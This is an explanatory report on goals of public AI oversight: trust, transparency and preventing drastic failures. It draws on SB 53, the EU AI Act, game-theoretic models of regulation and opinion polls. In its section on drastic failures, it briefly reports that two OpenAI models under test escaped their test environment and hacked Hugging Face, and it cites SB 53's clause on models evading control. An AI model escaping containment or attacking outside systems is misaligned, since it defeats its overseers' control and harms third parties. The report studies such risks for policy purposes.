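# Trust, transparency and the prevention of drastic failures as goals of public oversight of AI

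## What trust, transparency and drastic failure mean

In public oversight of AI, bodies that answer to the public, such as regulators, courts, legislatures and official investigators, supervise those who build and use AI. They have a fairly small set of tools. They can make a company disclose information or submit to an audit, which is a structured check against stated criteria. They can also certify that a system meets a standard, collect incident reports, have independent investigators examine an accident and, in some places, order an operator to switch a system off.

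Governments usually give three reasons for using these tools: people should be able to trust the AI systems they depend on, they should be able to find out what they need to know about those systems, and the worst failures should not happen. California's legislature put all three into the opening findings of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute from an online archive of AI laws, links greater transparency to "accountability, competition, and public trust" and warns of catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems.

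These goals may not support each other, although the findings describe them as if they do. A notice could reassure people without making AI safer, and an effective safety measure could do nothing for public trust if it were kept secret. Anyone assessing a tool should therefore ask whether it leads people to trust AI only as far as AI deserves, and whether the measures that raise confidence also make disaster less likely. People rarely give trust, transparency and drastic failure fixed meanings in public debate, and neither question can be answered without them.

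### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most influential definition of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Trust therefore requires having something to lose. People can cooperate without it. For example, an employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since employees won't confide in a boss who predictably punishes anyone who brings bad news.

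If the threat of fines keeps an AI company honest, its customers may be in the same position as the employee in the manager example. They use the product because a regulator has lowered the risk, and if they trust anything, it is the regulator. That would be a good outcome, but a survey asking people whether they trust AI could miss it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They treat trust as an attitude, which comes one step before the willingness to act that Mayer and colleagues call trust. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to switch it on. The difference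 between an attitude and a willingness matters a good deal to people who write questionnaires, but the important point for oversight is that both accounts distinguish trusting a system from using it.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much misuse it. The crew of an Airbus A320 let the autopilot fly them into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a broken navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads people to leave good machines unused, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Trust can also have what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that a large drop in the machine's capability produces only a small drop in trust.

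Trustworthiness is a quality of the machine or institution itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers use the word both for a system's real qualities and for an observer's impression of them. Public policy needs the first sense, because under the second a good advertising campaign would make a system more trustworthy. It also helps to specify what a system is trustworthy for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties the word to a "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment about how the system will behave. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, so the same system may be trustworthy on accuracy but not on privacy.

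They then define warranted trust as trust caused by trustworthiness. To test for it, they propose measuring how much people trust a system, changing how good it really is (by damaging it, say, or by improving its predictions), and measuring their trust again. The amount by which trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so people who trust the program will often be right. But people who trust it because of its interface would still do so if the model stopped working, so their trust is unwarranted even while the model works. The same test can show whether distrust is warranted.

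Trust, reliance and trustworthiness do not always occur together. Suppose a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to tell claimants what they can get. One claimant thinks the chatbot is hopeless, but she copies its answer into her form because the office has closed its phone line. She relies on it without trusting it. Her neighbour would take the chatbot's word, but his daughter fills in his forms, so he trusts it without relying on it. If the chatbot is wrong about the rules for self-employed people, and a self-employed claimant believes it because it writes fluently under the office's crest, he trusts a system that is not trustworthy for his purposes. If the chatbot is right nearly every time, but people avoid it because they have read about a scandal at another agency, it is trustworthy even though hardly anyone trusts it.

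Unwarranted trust is hardest to spot when the chatbot is accurate and the claimant who trusts it comes to no harm. If the crest persuaded her, she would trust the chatbot just as much after an update that made half its answers wrong. Her trust becomes warranted when it depends on the accuracy of the answers, for instance because a local advice charity tests the chatbot every month and warns its clients when the answers get worse.

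The charity illustrates what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which rests on a system's observed behaviour and on other people's evaluations of it. The alternative, intrinsic trust, requires the user to follow the system's reasoning and find it sound, and few claimants know benefits law well enough to do that. For most of the public, then, warranted trust has to come from experts, tests and track records, a category that roughly includes audits and certificates. The evaluation must itself be trustworthy, meaning that no system could pass it without being able to keep its commitment.

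Jacovi and colleagues confine this definition to AI models and consider it ill-defined for trust in a developer, because people have intentions and luck in a way that software does not. Applying warranted trust to a company or a regulator therefore extends the idea beyond its intended scope. The extension seems reasonable, since one can still ask whether confidence in an inspectorate would fall if the inspectors stopped inspecting, but nobody can test this as cleanly as they can test whether trust in a chatbot falls when its performance is degraded.

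### Transparency for whom

Transparency is the availability of relevant information about a system or its maker to someone able to use it. Disclosure is an act of giving information, and a company can disclose a great deal without becoming transparent if no recipient can use it. The word "transparency" can be confusing because people define it differently. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) lists seven definitions, from releasing enough detail for others to reproduce a system's performance to telling consumers in plain language how their data is used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested and SB 53 draws on, reduces transparency to what information a company should disclose and to whom.

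In practice the answers fall into five groups:

- **Notice that AI is in use.** This goes to everyone who meets the system and contains little beyond the bare fact, like a banner telling claimants that they are writing to a chatbot.
- **Explanation of a decision.** The person affected wants to know why the office cut her payment and what she could do about it.
- **Published facts about a model.** These cover matters such as training data, test results and known limits, often in documents called model cards or system cards. Anyone may read them, though researchers, journalists and business customers are the likeliest to.
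- **Confidential reports to a regulator.** These can contain what a company should not publish, such as security weaknesses. SB 53 requires some public reports and some confidential ones.
- **An account of a failure.** It comes afterwards, from the operator or an investigator, and serves the victims as well as anyone in a position to prevent a repetition.

Transparency that serves one of these audiences does little for the others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. They found that 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers felt that current practice reflected their needs very well, but only 28% of the users did. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of builders. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent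 audits were available for the AI tool they had in mind. The respondents were recruited through an online panel and personal contacts, so the figures are a poor guide to whole populations. They are also a poor guide to what companies publish, because the survey measured whether people *thought* information was available, but the gap between the groups is still wide enough to take seriously.

Users' needs also change with the task. When Smith and colleagues asked users to pick the three most useful features, 12% chose a statement of the system's limits for a low-stakes question, and 44% chose it for a health question.

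Sources differ somewhat on who should have priority in receiving disclosures. According to *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023), disclosure may have more effect when it goes to regulators or trained third parties than when it goes to the individuals concerned. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards publication because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. They accept, however, that some information should go only to an agency or a qualified auditor. Both views can be right about different information. Claimants can tell when their payments are wrong, and together they can reveal a pattern that no inspector had noticed, but they cannot judge whether a company properly tested its model for the ability to help with biological weapons.

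### Four kinds of drastic failure

A drastic failure causes harm that is very large, affects many people or is hard to reverse. Their causes differ so much that a measure against one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent another.

Wrongful decisions at scale happen when an organisation applies a faulty system to many cases. Each error may be modest, such as a refused payment or a false debt, and the failure has no obvious date. Accidents in physical systems, such as aircraft, cars or power grids, are easier to see and usually have a time and a place. In cases of misuse, the system may work as its makers intended, but someone uses it to cause harm. A system may also act outside its operators' control and do damage nobody asked for. In July 2026, for example, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Constantin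 reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). These categories can overlap. Software that picks military targets, for instance, can fail as a mass decision system and as a physical system at once.

SB 53 uses a narrower term, catastrophic risk. It applies to frontier models, which the statute defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to property damage and loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

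- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The numbers are a political choice more than a finding about danger. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and it was 50 by the time of the committee's analysis of the final bill.

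The definition leaves large gaps in its coverage of the four kinds of failure. It excludes wrongful decisions at scale. A benefits system that wrongly reclaimed $2 billion over three years would exceed the money threshold, but the losses would not come from a single incident, and an honest mistake about a debt is not theft. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly contrasts the statute's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

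Most physical accidents fall outside the definition as well. If a frontier model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and 60 workers died, the accident would not count, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or evaded anyone's control. The definition covers only some misuse. Help with a biological weapon counts, but a gang directing a model step by step through an attack on hospital computers seems not to, because the clause on cyberattacks applies only where meaningful human oversight is missing. The exception for lawful federal activity probably excludes most American military use too. Other laws, such as aviation rules and product liability, deal with some of these cases.

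The remaining kind, systems outside their operators' control, fits the definition best. Thresholds matter even here, since California said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

### The chain that policy assumes

Most transparency laws are based on a causal chain that officials seldom write out in full. A company or agency discloses information, and someone competent examines it and finds faults. The company corrects them because it fears embarrassment, lawsuits or a regulator. Corrected systems fail less often, so people come to trust them. Bommasani and colleagues describe much of this sequence, but add that transparency is only a means, and often insufficient without some way to verify what companies disclose.

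Disclosure may also raise trust directly, because openness looks honest, without anyone having checked or repaired anything. The legislature's finding that transparency can advance public trust is compatible with either route. Trust gained without checks or repairs fails the test of Jacovi and colleagues, even if the system happens to be good. It could also do harm if people who feel reassured stop asking questions.

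Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Researchers can measure disclosure largely by counting. They can score what companies publish and check whether the duties in a law already in force have produced any reports. Whether scrutiny follows depends on who can understand the material. Surveys like that of Smith and colleagues can help show this, as can experiments that test whether people catch more of a system's errors when they have a label or an explanation.

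Researchers can use arguments and formal models to work out when scrutiny would lead a company to repair a fault rather than conceal it, but not to show how often those conditions hold. Case reports give better evidence of this, because an investigator can establish who knew of a fault, who gave warning and whether anyone acted. But investigators mostly study failures, so their reports mainly cover cases where scrutiny did not lead to correction. Enforcement records show whether regulators ever use their power to stop a system.

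Safety tests provide some evidence about whether correction makes failures rarer, because they can show that a repaired model no longer does a particular thing under test conditions. They provide much less evidence about failures so rare that even a dangerous system would usually complete the test without one.

The last link, from fewer failures to warranted trust, is the easiest to mismeasure. Surveys and citizens' panels record how much people trust AI and what they say would change their minds, but a high level of trust could reflect good systems or good advertising. To tell which, researchers need an experiment that varies the system's actual quality and gives participants something to lose if it fails. An experiment that changes only the label or certificate measures how much trust can change when the system doesn't.

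## Arguments and models of how oversight could earn trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill says in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that more trust is "not an intelligent aim in this life". She thinks people should try to trust only the trustworthy, so she would not count it as a gain if a certificate raised trust in a system that stayed the same. Regulators can't do this for people, who must give or withhold trust themselves. They can only make institutions more trustworthy and help people see which ones are.

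### Whether more information helps people judge

O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies this to oversight. In her examples, investors wrongly trusted Bernard Madoff, who defrauded them, and some parents wrongly distrusted the MMR vaccine, which left their children exposed to measles. Opinion polls can't show whether trust or distrust is well placed. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but someone who trusts doctors in general may have good reason to distrust her own. To place her trust well, she needs evidence about that doctor, which is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

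In O'Neill's account, systems of accountability such as audits and inspections have two uses. They give institutions a reason to behave well, because someone may find and punish bad behaviour, and they give non-experts evidence about whom to trust. A system can succeed at one and fail at the other. A trustworthy doctor, for instance, may have a patient sign a consent form she can't understand, and she may end up trusting him less than if he had given her a short, honest account. School league tables are easy to read, but they treat a pass in one subject as worth the same as a pass in any other, which many people doubt. A company choosing between a 200-page report on its AI model and a green label has much the same problem, since non-experts may not understand the report and the label may oversimplify.

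O'Neill wants accountability that does both jobs, though she doesn't describe it in detail because it would differ from field to field. Her examples are more persuasive than her general evidence. She points out that institutions spent two or three decades strengthening accountability while polls mostly recorded falling trust. But she rejects polls as a guide to where trust belongs, and if inspectors uncover real incompetence, trust ought to fall. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) takes a case from her work that raises the same doubt. Britain required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, and the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. Whether that was a failure depends on how much trust the laboratories deserved. Laux and colleagues add that even if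 openness fails to build trust, secrecy wouldn't necessarily build it either.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question a more basic assumption, that whoever can see a system can also understand and govern it. They present ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, focusing mainly on algorithms. Suppose a benefits office published all the numbers that make up its chatbot's model. An advice charity could study them for years without learning why the chatbot gives self-employed people wrong answers. A university team might find out by experimenting with the model, but it could not make the office correct the fault.

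Defenders of transparency can accept all of this. The university team needed access to the model to find the fault, so openness was useful but not enough. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Someone in that audience, or someone backing it, also needs the power to get the fault fixed.

### Leaving the judgment to an authority

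Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that ordinary citizens can't be that audience. Most researchers who study trust in AI imagine a user who assesses a particular system and decides whether to adopt it. But members of the public meet AI inside other products and decisions, often without noticing, and there are far too many systems for anyone to assess. They usually can't refuse it either, so their distrust puts little commercial pressure on companies to improve.

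People already cope with this problem elsewhere by trusting the rules of a system and those who enforce them. Knowles and Richards take three elements of such trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. An institution needs symbols whose meaning people share, such as a doctor's white coat. It also needs norms, which it maintains by visibly punishing those who break them, and officials with enough power to do so. For AI, companies would document their systems in a standard form, and expert auditors would examine the documents and penalise failures. Decisions about earlier systems would build up into something like case law. Officials would also announce when they had found a harmful system and stopped its use.

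Knowles and Richards go further and propose that explaining to the public how AI works would erode trust, because it implies that people must judge the systems for themselves. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no experiment to support it. It also fits a little awkwardly with their support for lawsuits by members of the public. They suggest that litigants would learn more from documents recording who judged a system good enough, and why, than from a simplified account of how it works. This seems right for a challenge to the whole system, but a claimant whose payment has stopped also needs to know why it stopped.

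A larger difficulty is that the authority must also deserve trust. Laux and colleagues note that groups with a history of suffering discrimination may reasonably distrust credentials that everyone else accepts. Signs of authority, such as a white coat, can also make an impostor look trustworthy. A regulator could follow much of the advice on how to look trustworthy by announcing the withdrawal of three systems a year while ignoring thirty worse ones.

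Knowles and Richards partly answer this by arguing that power inspires more trust when other parts of the system can check it. One could add that a citizen is better able to judge one regulator's record than thousands of AI systems, especially if courts and journalists also examine that record. The argument then depends on whether the regulator publishes something courts and journalists can examine, and on whether people want such an authority at all, which surveys can measure.

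Laux and colleagues examined the European Commission's 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act. The Commission believed that lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, and it wanted a law that would increase use as well as deal with risks. Its draft banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required high-risk systems to pass an assessment before sale, with any remaining risk at an "acceptable" level. In effect, the Commission treated a system with acceptable risks as trustworthy.

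Laux and colleagues object that what counts as acceptable is a value judgment, which the draft mostly left to technical experts who would often work for the developer, which has an interest in selling the system. They also object to a single verdict before sale, because a system and the institution using it have to remain trustworthy through continuing controls, communication and accountability. It is also unclear whether acceptable risk leads to trust. Surveys find that the two are correlated, but people may accept a risk because they already trust the regulator, in which case the Act needs public trust before it can produce any. Laux and colleagues report that none of the empirical studies they analysed had EU citizens as participants.

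*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* presents the Act more favourably, as a division of labour. The Act's risk categories and the CE mark on approved high-risk systems serve as proxies for trustworthiness, and human regulators oversee how companies earn the mark. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, a limit on risk is a commitment that an inspector can check, whereas nobody can inspect a system for "deserving trust" in general. This justifies having a threshold, but it doesn't settle who should set it or how a buyer would know that an approved system still met it after an update.

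### A game of users, developers and regulators

These arguments mostly assume that an authority with enough power will use it. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask why it would, since enforcement is expensive and a regulator may have its own interests. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best strategy.

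Each round of their game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it, or refuses it. The developer builds safely or cuts corners, and the regulator enforces the rules or is lenient. Trust here means little more than reliance, because users in the model cannot adopt a system they distrust.

A user who adopts a safe system gains *b*<sub>U</sub>. An unsafe one gives her ε times as much, where ε is negative if the system harms her and positive if it is merely worse than a safe one. The developer earns *b*<sub>P</sub> from each adoption, pays *c*<sub>P</sub> extra to build safely, and loses *u* if a regulator punishes it. The regulator receives *b*<sub>R</sub> in funding whenever a user adopts, and pays *c*<sub>R</sub> to enforce and a further *v* to punish a developer. The bracketed numbers in the table are the values from simulations with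 cheap regulation.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | *b*<sub>U</sub> (4) | *b*<sub>P</sub> − *c*<sub>P</sub> (3.5) | *b*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub> (3.5) |
| Trusts | Safe | Lenient | *b*<sub>U</sub> (4) | *b*<sub>P</sub> − *c*<sub>P</sub> (3.5) | *b*<sub>R</sub> (4) |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | ε*b*<sub>U</sub> (4ε) | *b*<sub>P</sub> − *u* (2.5) | *b*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub> − *v* (3) |
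| Trusts | Unsafe | Lenient | ε*b*<sub>U</sub> (4ε) | *b*<sub>P</sub> (4) | *b*<sub>R</sub> (4) |
| Refuses | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −*c*<sub>P</sub> (−0.5) | −*c*<sub>R</sub> (−0.5) |
| Refuses | Safe | Lenient | 0 | −*c*<sub>P</sub> (−0.5) | 0 |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −*c*<sub>R</sub> (−0.5) |
| Refuses | Unsafe | Lenient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the simulations with 100 players of each kind, a player compares payoffs with another member of the same group and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>), where *d* is the other player's advantage and β measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. These simulations set β to 0.1, so an advantage of one point gives only a 52.5% chance of copying. Successful strategies therefore spread slowly, and players often copy someone with a lower payoff. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random.

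Let *x* be the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers who build safely and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. On average, an enforcing regulator earns *c*<sub>R</sub> + *x*(1 − *y*)*v* less than a lenient one. A regulator's funding depends on adoption whether or not it enforces, so enforcing only lowers its payoff, and eventually no regulator enforces. A larger fine makes no difference, because no regulator is left to impose it. Developers gain *uxz* − *c*<sub>P</sub> by building safely, which is negative once *z* is zero, so they stop doing so. Users then refuse AI if unsafe systems harm them, but all adopt it if unsafe systems still do them some good. In the second case, a survey would find that every user trusts AI even though none of the systems are safe.

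Alalawi and colleagues first try to solve this by having governments pay regulators a reward, *b*<sub>fo</sub>, for each unsafe developer they catch. Regulators then gain from enforcement if *x*(1 − *y*)(*b*<sub>fo</sub> − *v*) is greater than *c*<sub>R</sub>, the cost of regulating. Even when every user trusts and every developer is unsafe, the reward has to exceed the combined cost of regulating and punishing. In the simulations, that combined cost is 1 when the cost of regulating is low (*c*<sub>R</sub> = 0.5) and 5.5 when it is high (*c*<sub>R</sub> = 5).

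A sufficient reward also disappears once developers become safe, because regulators then have nobody to catch. In one set of runs, the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5, and enforcement costs 0.5. If all users trust, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from building safely only while more than a third of regulators enforce. So regulators enforce more, developers become safer, regulators enforce less, and developers become unsafe again. In the runs that settle into this cycle, users trust throughout. Where unsafe AI is harmful, the reward fails entirely in the simulations with 100 players of each kind, because users never adopt AI and regulators earn the reward only when users do.

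A government could avoid the cycle by paying for good inspection regardless of what inspectors find. But it would then need a way to tell an inspector who finds nothing because companies are behaving well from one who isn't looking.

The second solution relies on users, who learn each regulator's reputation before the game and adopt only if the regulator is known to enforce. A lenient regulator now loses its funding. The advantage of enforcing becomes *b*<sub>R</sub>*x* − *c*<sub>R</sub> + (*b*<sub>fo</sub> − *v*)*x*(1 − *y*). The important difference is the first term, which doesn't vanish when developers are safe. If every user trusts conditionally and every developer is safe, the advantage is *b*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>. With *b*<sub>R</sub> at 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, that is 3.5, and the simulations settle on trust, safety and enforcement whatever the reward. With an enforcement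 cost of 5, the advantage is −1 and the arrangement collapses. If unsafe AI still has some value to users, they can then be worse off than if they trusted blindly, because they give up that value and get no safe systems in return.

Conditional trust also fails if users have no reliable information about regulators. Alalawi and colleagues assume that reputations are public, and suggest that academics and commentators could help make them public. Knowles and Richards's argument suggests that the threat to a regulator's funding also works only if users can refuse the AI. A claimant who has to deal with the benefits office cannot refuse it. For such people, voters or courts would have to apply the pressure that customers apply in the model.

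### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how enforcement connects to the decision to trust. Suppose a user gains 1 from a safe system and loses 4 from an unsafe one. If the system has a probability *p* of being safe, her expected gain from using it is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. If she thinks three in four systems are safe, she should refuse to use one, even though most would serve her well.

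The developer compares the cost of safety with the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator catches it. Changing one figure at a time can reverse the decision:

| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | Cost of safety | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €10m | €1m | €2m | Cut corners |
| 30% | €10m | €3m | €2m | Build safely |
| 10% | €30m | €3m | €2m | Build safely |
| 30% | €10m | €3m | €4m | Cut corners |

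In an example with ten developers, building safely costs the first €1 million, the second €2 million and so on up to €10 million. The fine is €19 million and the regulator catches half of all offenders, so the expected fine is €9.5 million and nine developers build safely. A user who picks a system at random can expect 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5, and is right to trust. Then the regulator quietly loses half its inspectors and catches only a quarter of offenders. The expected fine falls to €4.75 million, only four developers still build safely, and the same user can expect to lose 2.

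The law and the fine are the same, so nothing she is likely to read about has changed. If her trust also stays the same, it was never warranted in the sense used by Jacovi and colleagues. To adjust it, she would need to know the detection rate, which regulators themselves find hard to measure because they don't know how many offenders they miss.

Drastic failures make both calculations harder. If the user loses 999 instead of 4 when a system is unsafe, she should use it only if the chance that it is safe is above 99.9%, and she can't learn from any amount of ordinary experience whether that chance is 99.9% or 99%. A developer, meanwhile, can't pay more than it owns. One with €50 million and a 10% chance of detection never faces an expected fine above €5 million, however large the legal penalty, so if safety costs more than that, fines alone won't give it enough reason to make the system safe.

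### Users who keep checking

In reality, people can use a system many times and change their minds about it. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, a group that overlaps with the team behind the earlier model, therefore treat trust as checking less often. Regulators are no longer players, and a fixed penalty for unsafe developers takes their place. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds, each check costs the user something, and users choose among five strategies:

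- always adopt, without checking;
- never adopt;
- check every round, and go on adopting only while the developer is safe;
- check every round until the developer has been safe three times running, then adopt and check a quarter of the time, returning to full checks after bad news;
- check every round until the developer has been unsafe three times running, then refuse and check a quarter of the time, in case it improves.

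When the developer is safe, a user following the fourth strategy checks an average of 4.75 times in ten rounds, so trust saves this user about half the effort.

Checking gives developers a reason to be safe, because an unsafe developer loses a user who checks after the first round. In the simulations, a developer gains 4 from adoption, while safety reduces its payoff by 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe reduces it by only 0.1. With a user who never checks, an unsafe developer therefore gets 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. With a user who checks, the unsafe developer's average drops to 0.39. These payoffs imply that, if all users are willing to adopt, safe developers get a higher average payoff as long as more than about 11% of users check, which also protects the users who don't.

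That protection also gives users in the minority a reason to stop checking, since they save money by not checking developers who are already safe. When checks are cheap, this incentive is weak, and in the simulations all developers come to build safely despite the tiny penalty. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rises and collapses in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and users abandon the technology. In another version, where players learn by trial and error, safety survives somewhat higher costs because a few users keep trying vigilant strategies.

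Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, and safe AI that everybody uses. The last is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. But where unsafe AI is harmful, the outcome in which nobody uses AI is also stable, no matter how large the penalty, because developers with no customers have no reason to pay for safety. A country that raises its fines may therefore still need vigilant users to escape general distrust.

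Bashir and colleagues argue that this supports standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations, all of which make checking easier. In the model, a check reveals whether the developer is safe, but ordinary users cannot check for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Easier checks reduce those dangers only if specialists carry them out.

### What the games leave out

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the three roles in the earlier game to language models. A prompt described the game and its payoffs, and three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, or three of Mistral Large, chose their moves without communicating. In single games with GPT-4o, conditional trust made users more trusting and the other players more compliant, even when regulation was expensive. Conditional trust had the opposite effect with Mistral Large. Users refused,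 developers cut corners and regulators were lenient, even when regulation was cheap.

Since the rules and payoffs were identical, the difference must come from the language models. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with attitudes in their training data. The experiment is a useful warning to anyone who wants AI agents to help run a regulator. It is poor evidence about human users, because it doesn't show which of the two models, if either, behaves as people would.

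The mathematical games have a similar gap, because researchers chose the payoffs to explore what would happen, and nobody has measured what a safe chatbot is worth to a claimant or what leniency is worth to an inspectorate. The results show which incentives conflict, and sometimes where the tipping point is for a given set of numbers, but a government can't use them to decide how large a fine to set. The payoffs also leave out harm to bystanders, so a user in these games who gets good service from an AI model has no reason to reject it, even if it could help a stranger attack a hospital.

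Copying successful people may also be a poor way to avoid rare disasters. If an unsafe system fails catastrophically once in twenty years, the developers who cut corners and the users who adopted it early will look successful for most of that time, so others will copy them.

The most hopeful result, that discerning users can keep regulators honest, depends on an assumption about psychology. Alalawi and colleagues include users who withdraw their trust when they learn that a regulator has stopped enforcing. If most people are instead satisfied with any official-looking certificate, the lenient regulator keeps its funding and developers have no reason to pay for safety. Only surveys and experiments with real people, including experiments on audits, can show which kind of user is more common.

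## What surveys and citizens' panels show

When pollsters ask about trust in AI, they may mean trust in what a chatbot tells people, in the company that built it, or in the government responsible for regulating it. Each can change without the others. A law that made chatbots more accurate could raise trust in their answers without improving the companies' reputations. If a scandal at the regulator lowered trust in the government, people could still trust the answers as much as before.

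Knowles and Richards propose that an authority judge AI on the public's behalf. Polls in Britain and the United States suggest that most people want such an authority, but give much less reason to think they would trust it once it was set up.

### Trust in what AI produces

Americans are using AI more, but they don't seem to trust its information any more than before. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of a random sample of 1,397 US adults in March 2026. It found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and 27% had used it to analyse data, up from 17%. When asked how much of the time they thought they could trust information generated by AI, 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever". A year earlier, 22% had given one of the two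 most trusting answers, according to The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence*. The one-point difference is within the margin of error of 3.3 points.

Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls the contradiction between use and trust "striking", but people can rely on a system they don't trust, like the benefits claimant who copied down the answer of a chatbot she thought hopeless. They can also choose when to rely on it. Someone who asks for a recipe loses little if it is bad, and someone who asks for a few lines of computer code can run them to see whether they work. People who use AI selectively in this way may accurately describe their trust as "only some of the time".

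The flat average could also hide changes in opposite directions. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each year, and the share who said they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. If wary people started using AI while regular users grew more confident, the overall figure could stay the same. Pollsters would have to re-interview the same people to rule this out.

Familiarity with AI may affect how much people trust it. In the 2026 poll, 26% of people who said they knew a good amount about AI trusted its information at least most of the time, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But people who said they knew a great deal were also the most worried, with half very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar pattern,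 in which people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about particular risks.

People can use AI regularly and still worry about the harm it could do. A person who uses a chatbot every day learns how often it gets ordinary facts wrong, but learns almost nothing about whether someone could use a similar model to attack a hospital. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* notes that British adults with good personal experiences of AI remain worried about its effects on society. Governments that hope wider use will settle public fears may therefore be disappointed. YouGov polled 1,287 US adults online in December 2025 and likewise concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust, especially where personal data, finance or health was involved.

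People remain cautious about an AI system even when pollsters tell them to assume it is good. Quinnipiac asked respondents to suppose an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. A computer scientist at the university attributes this to lack of trust. It could equally reflect a sensible belief that two readers catch more than one does, or a wish for someone to hold responsible if the scan is misread.

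### Trust in companies and in government

Americans have little confidence in AI companies and slightly less in the government that would regulate them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 67% had not too much confidence or none in the government, up from 62% in August 2024. The figure for companies was 59% both times. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in the companies.

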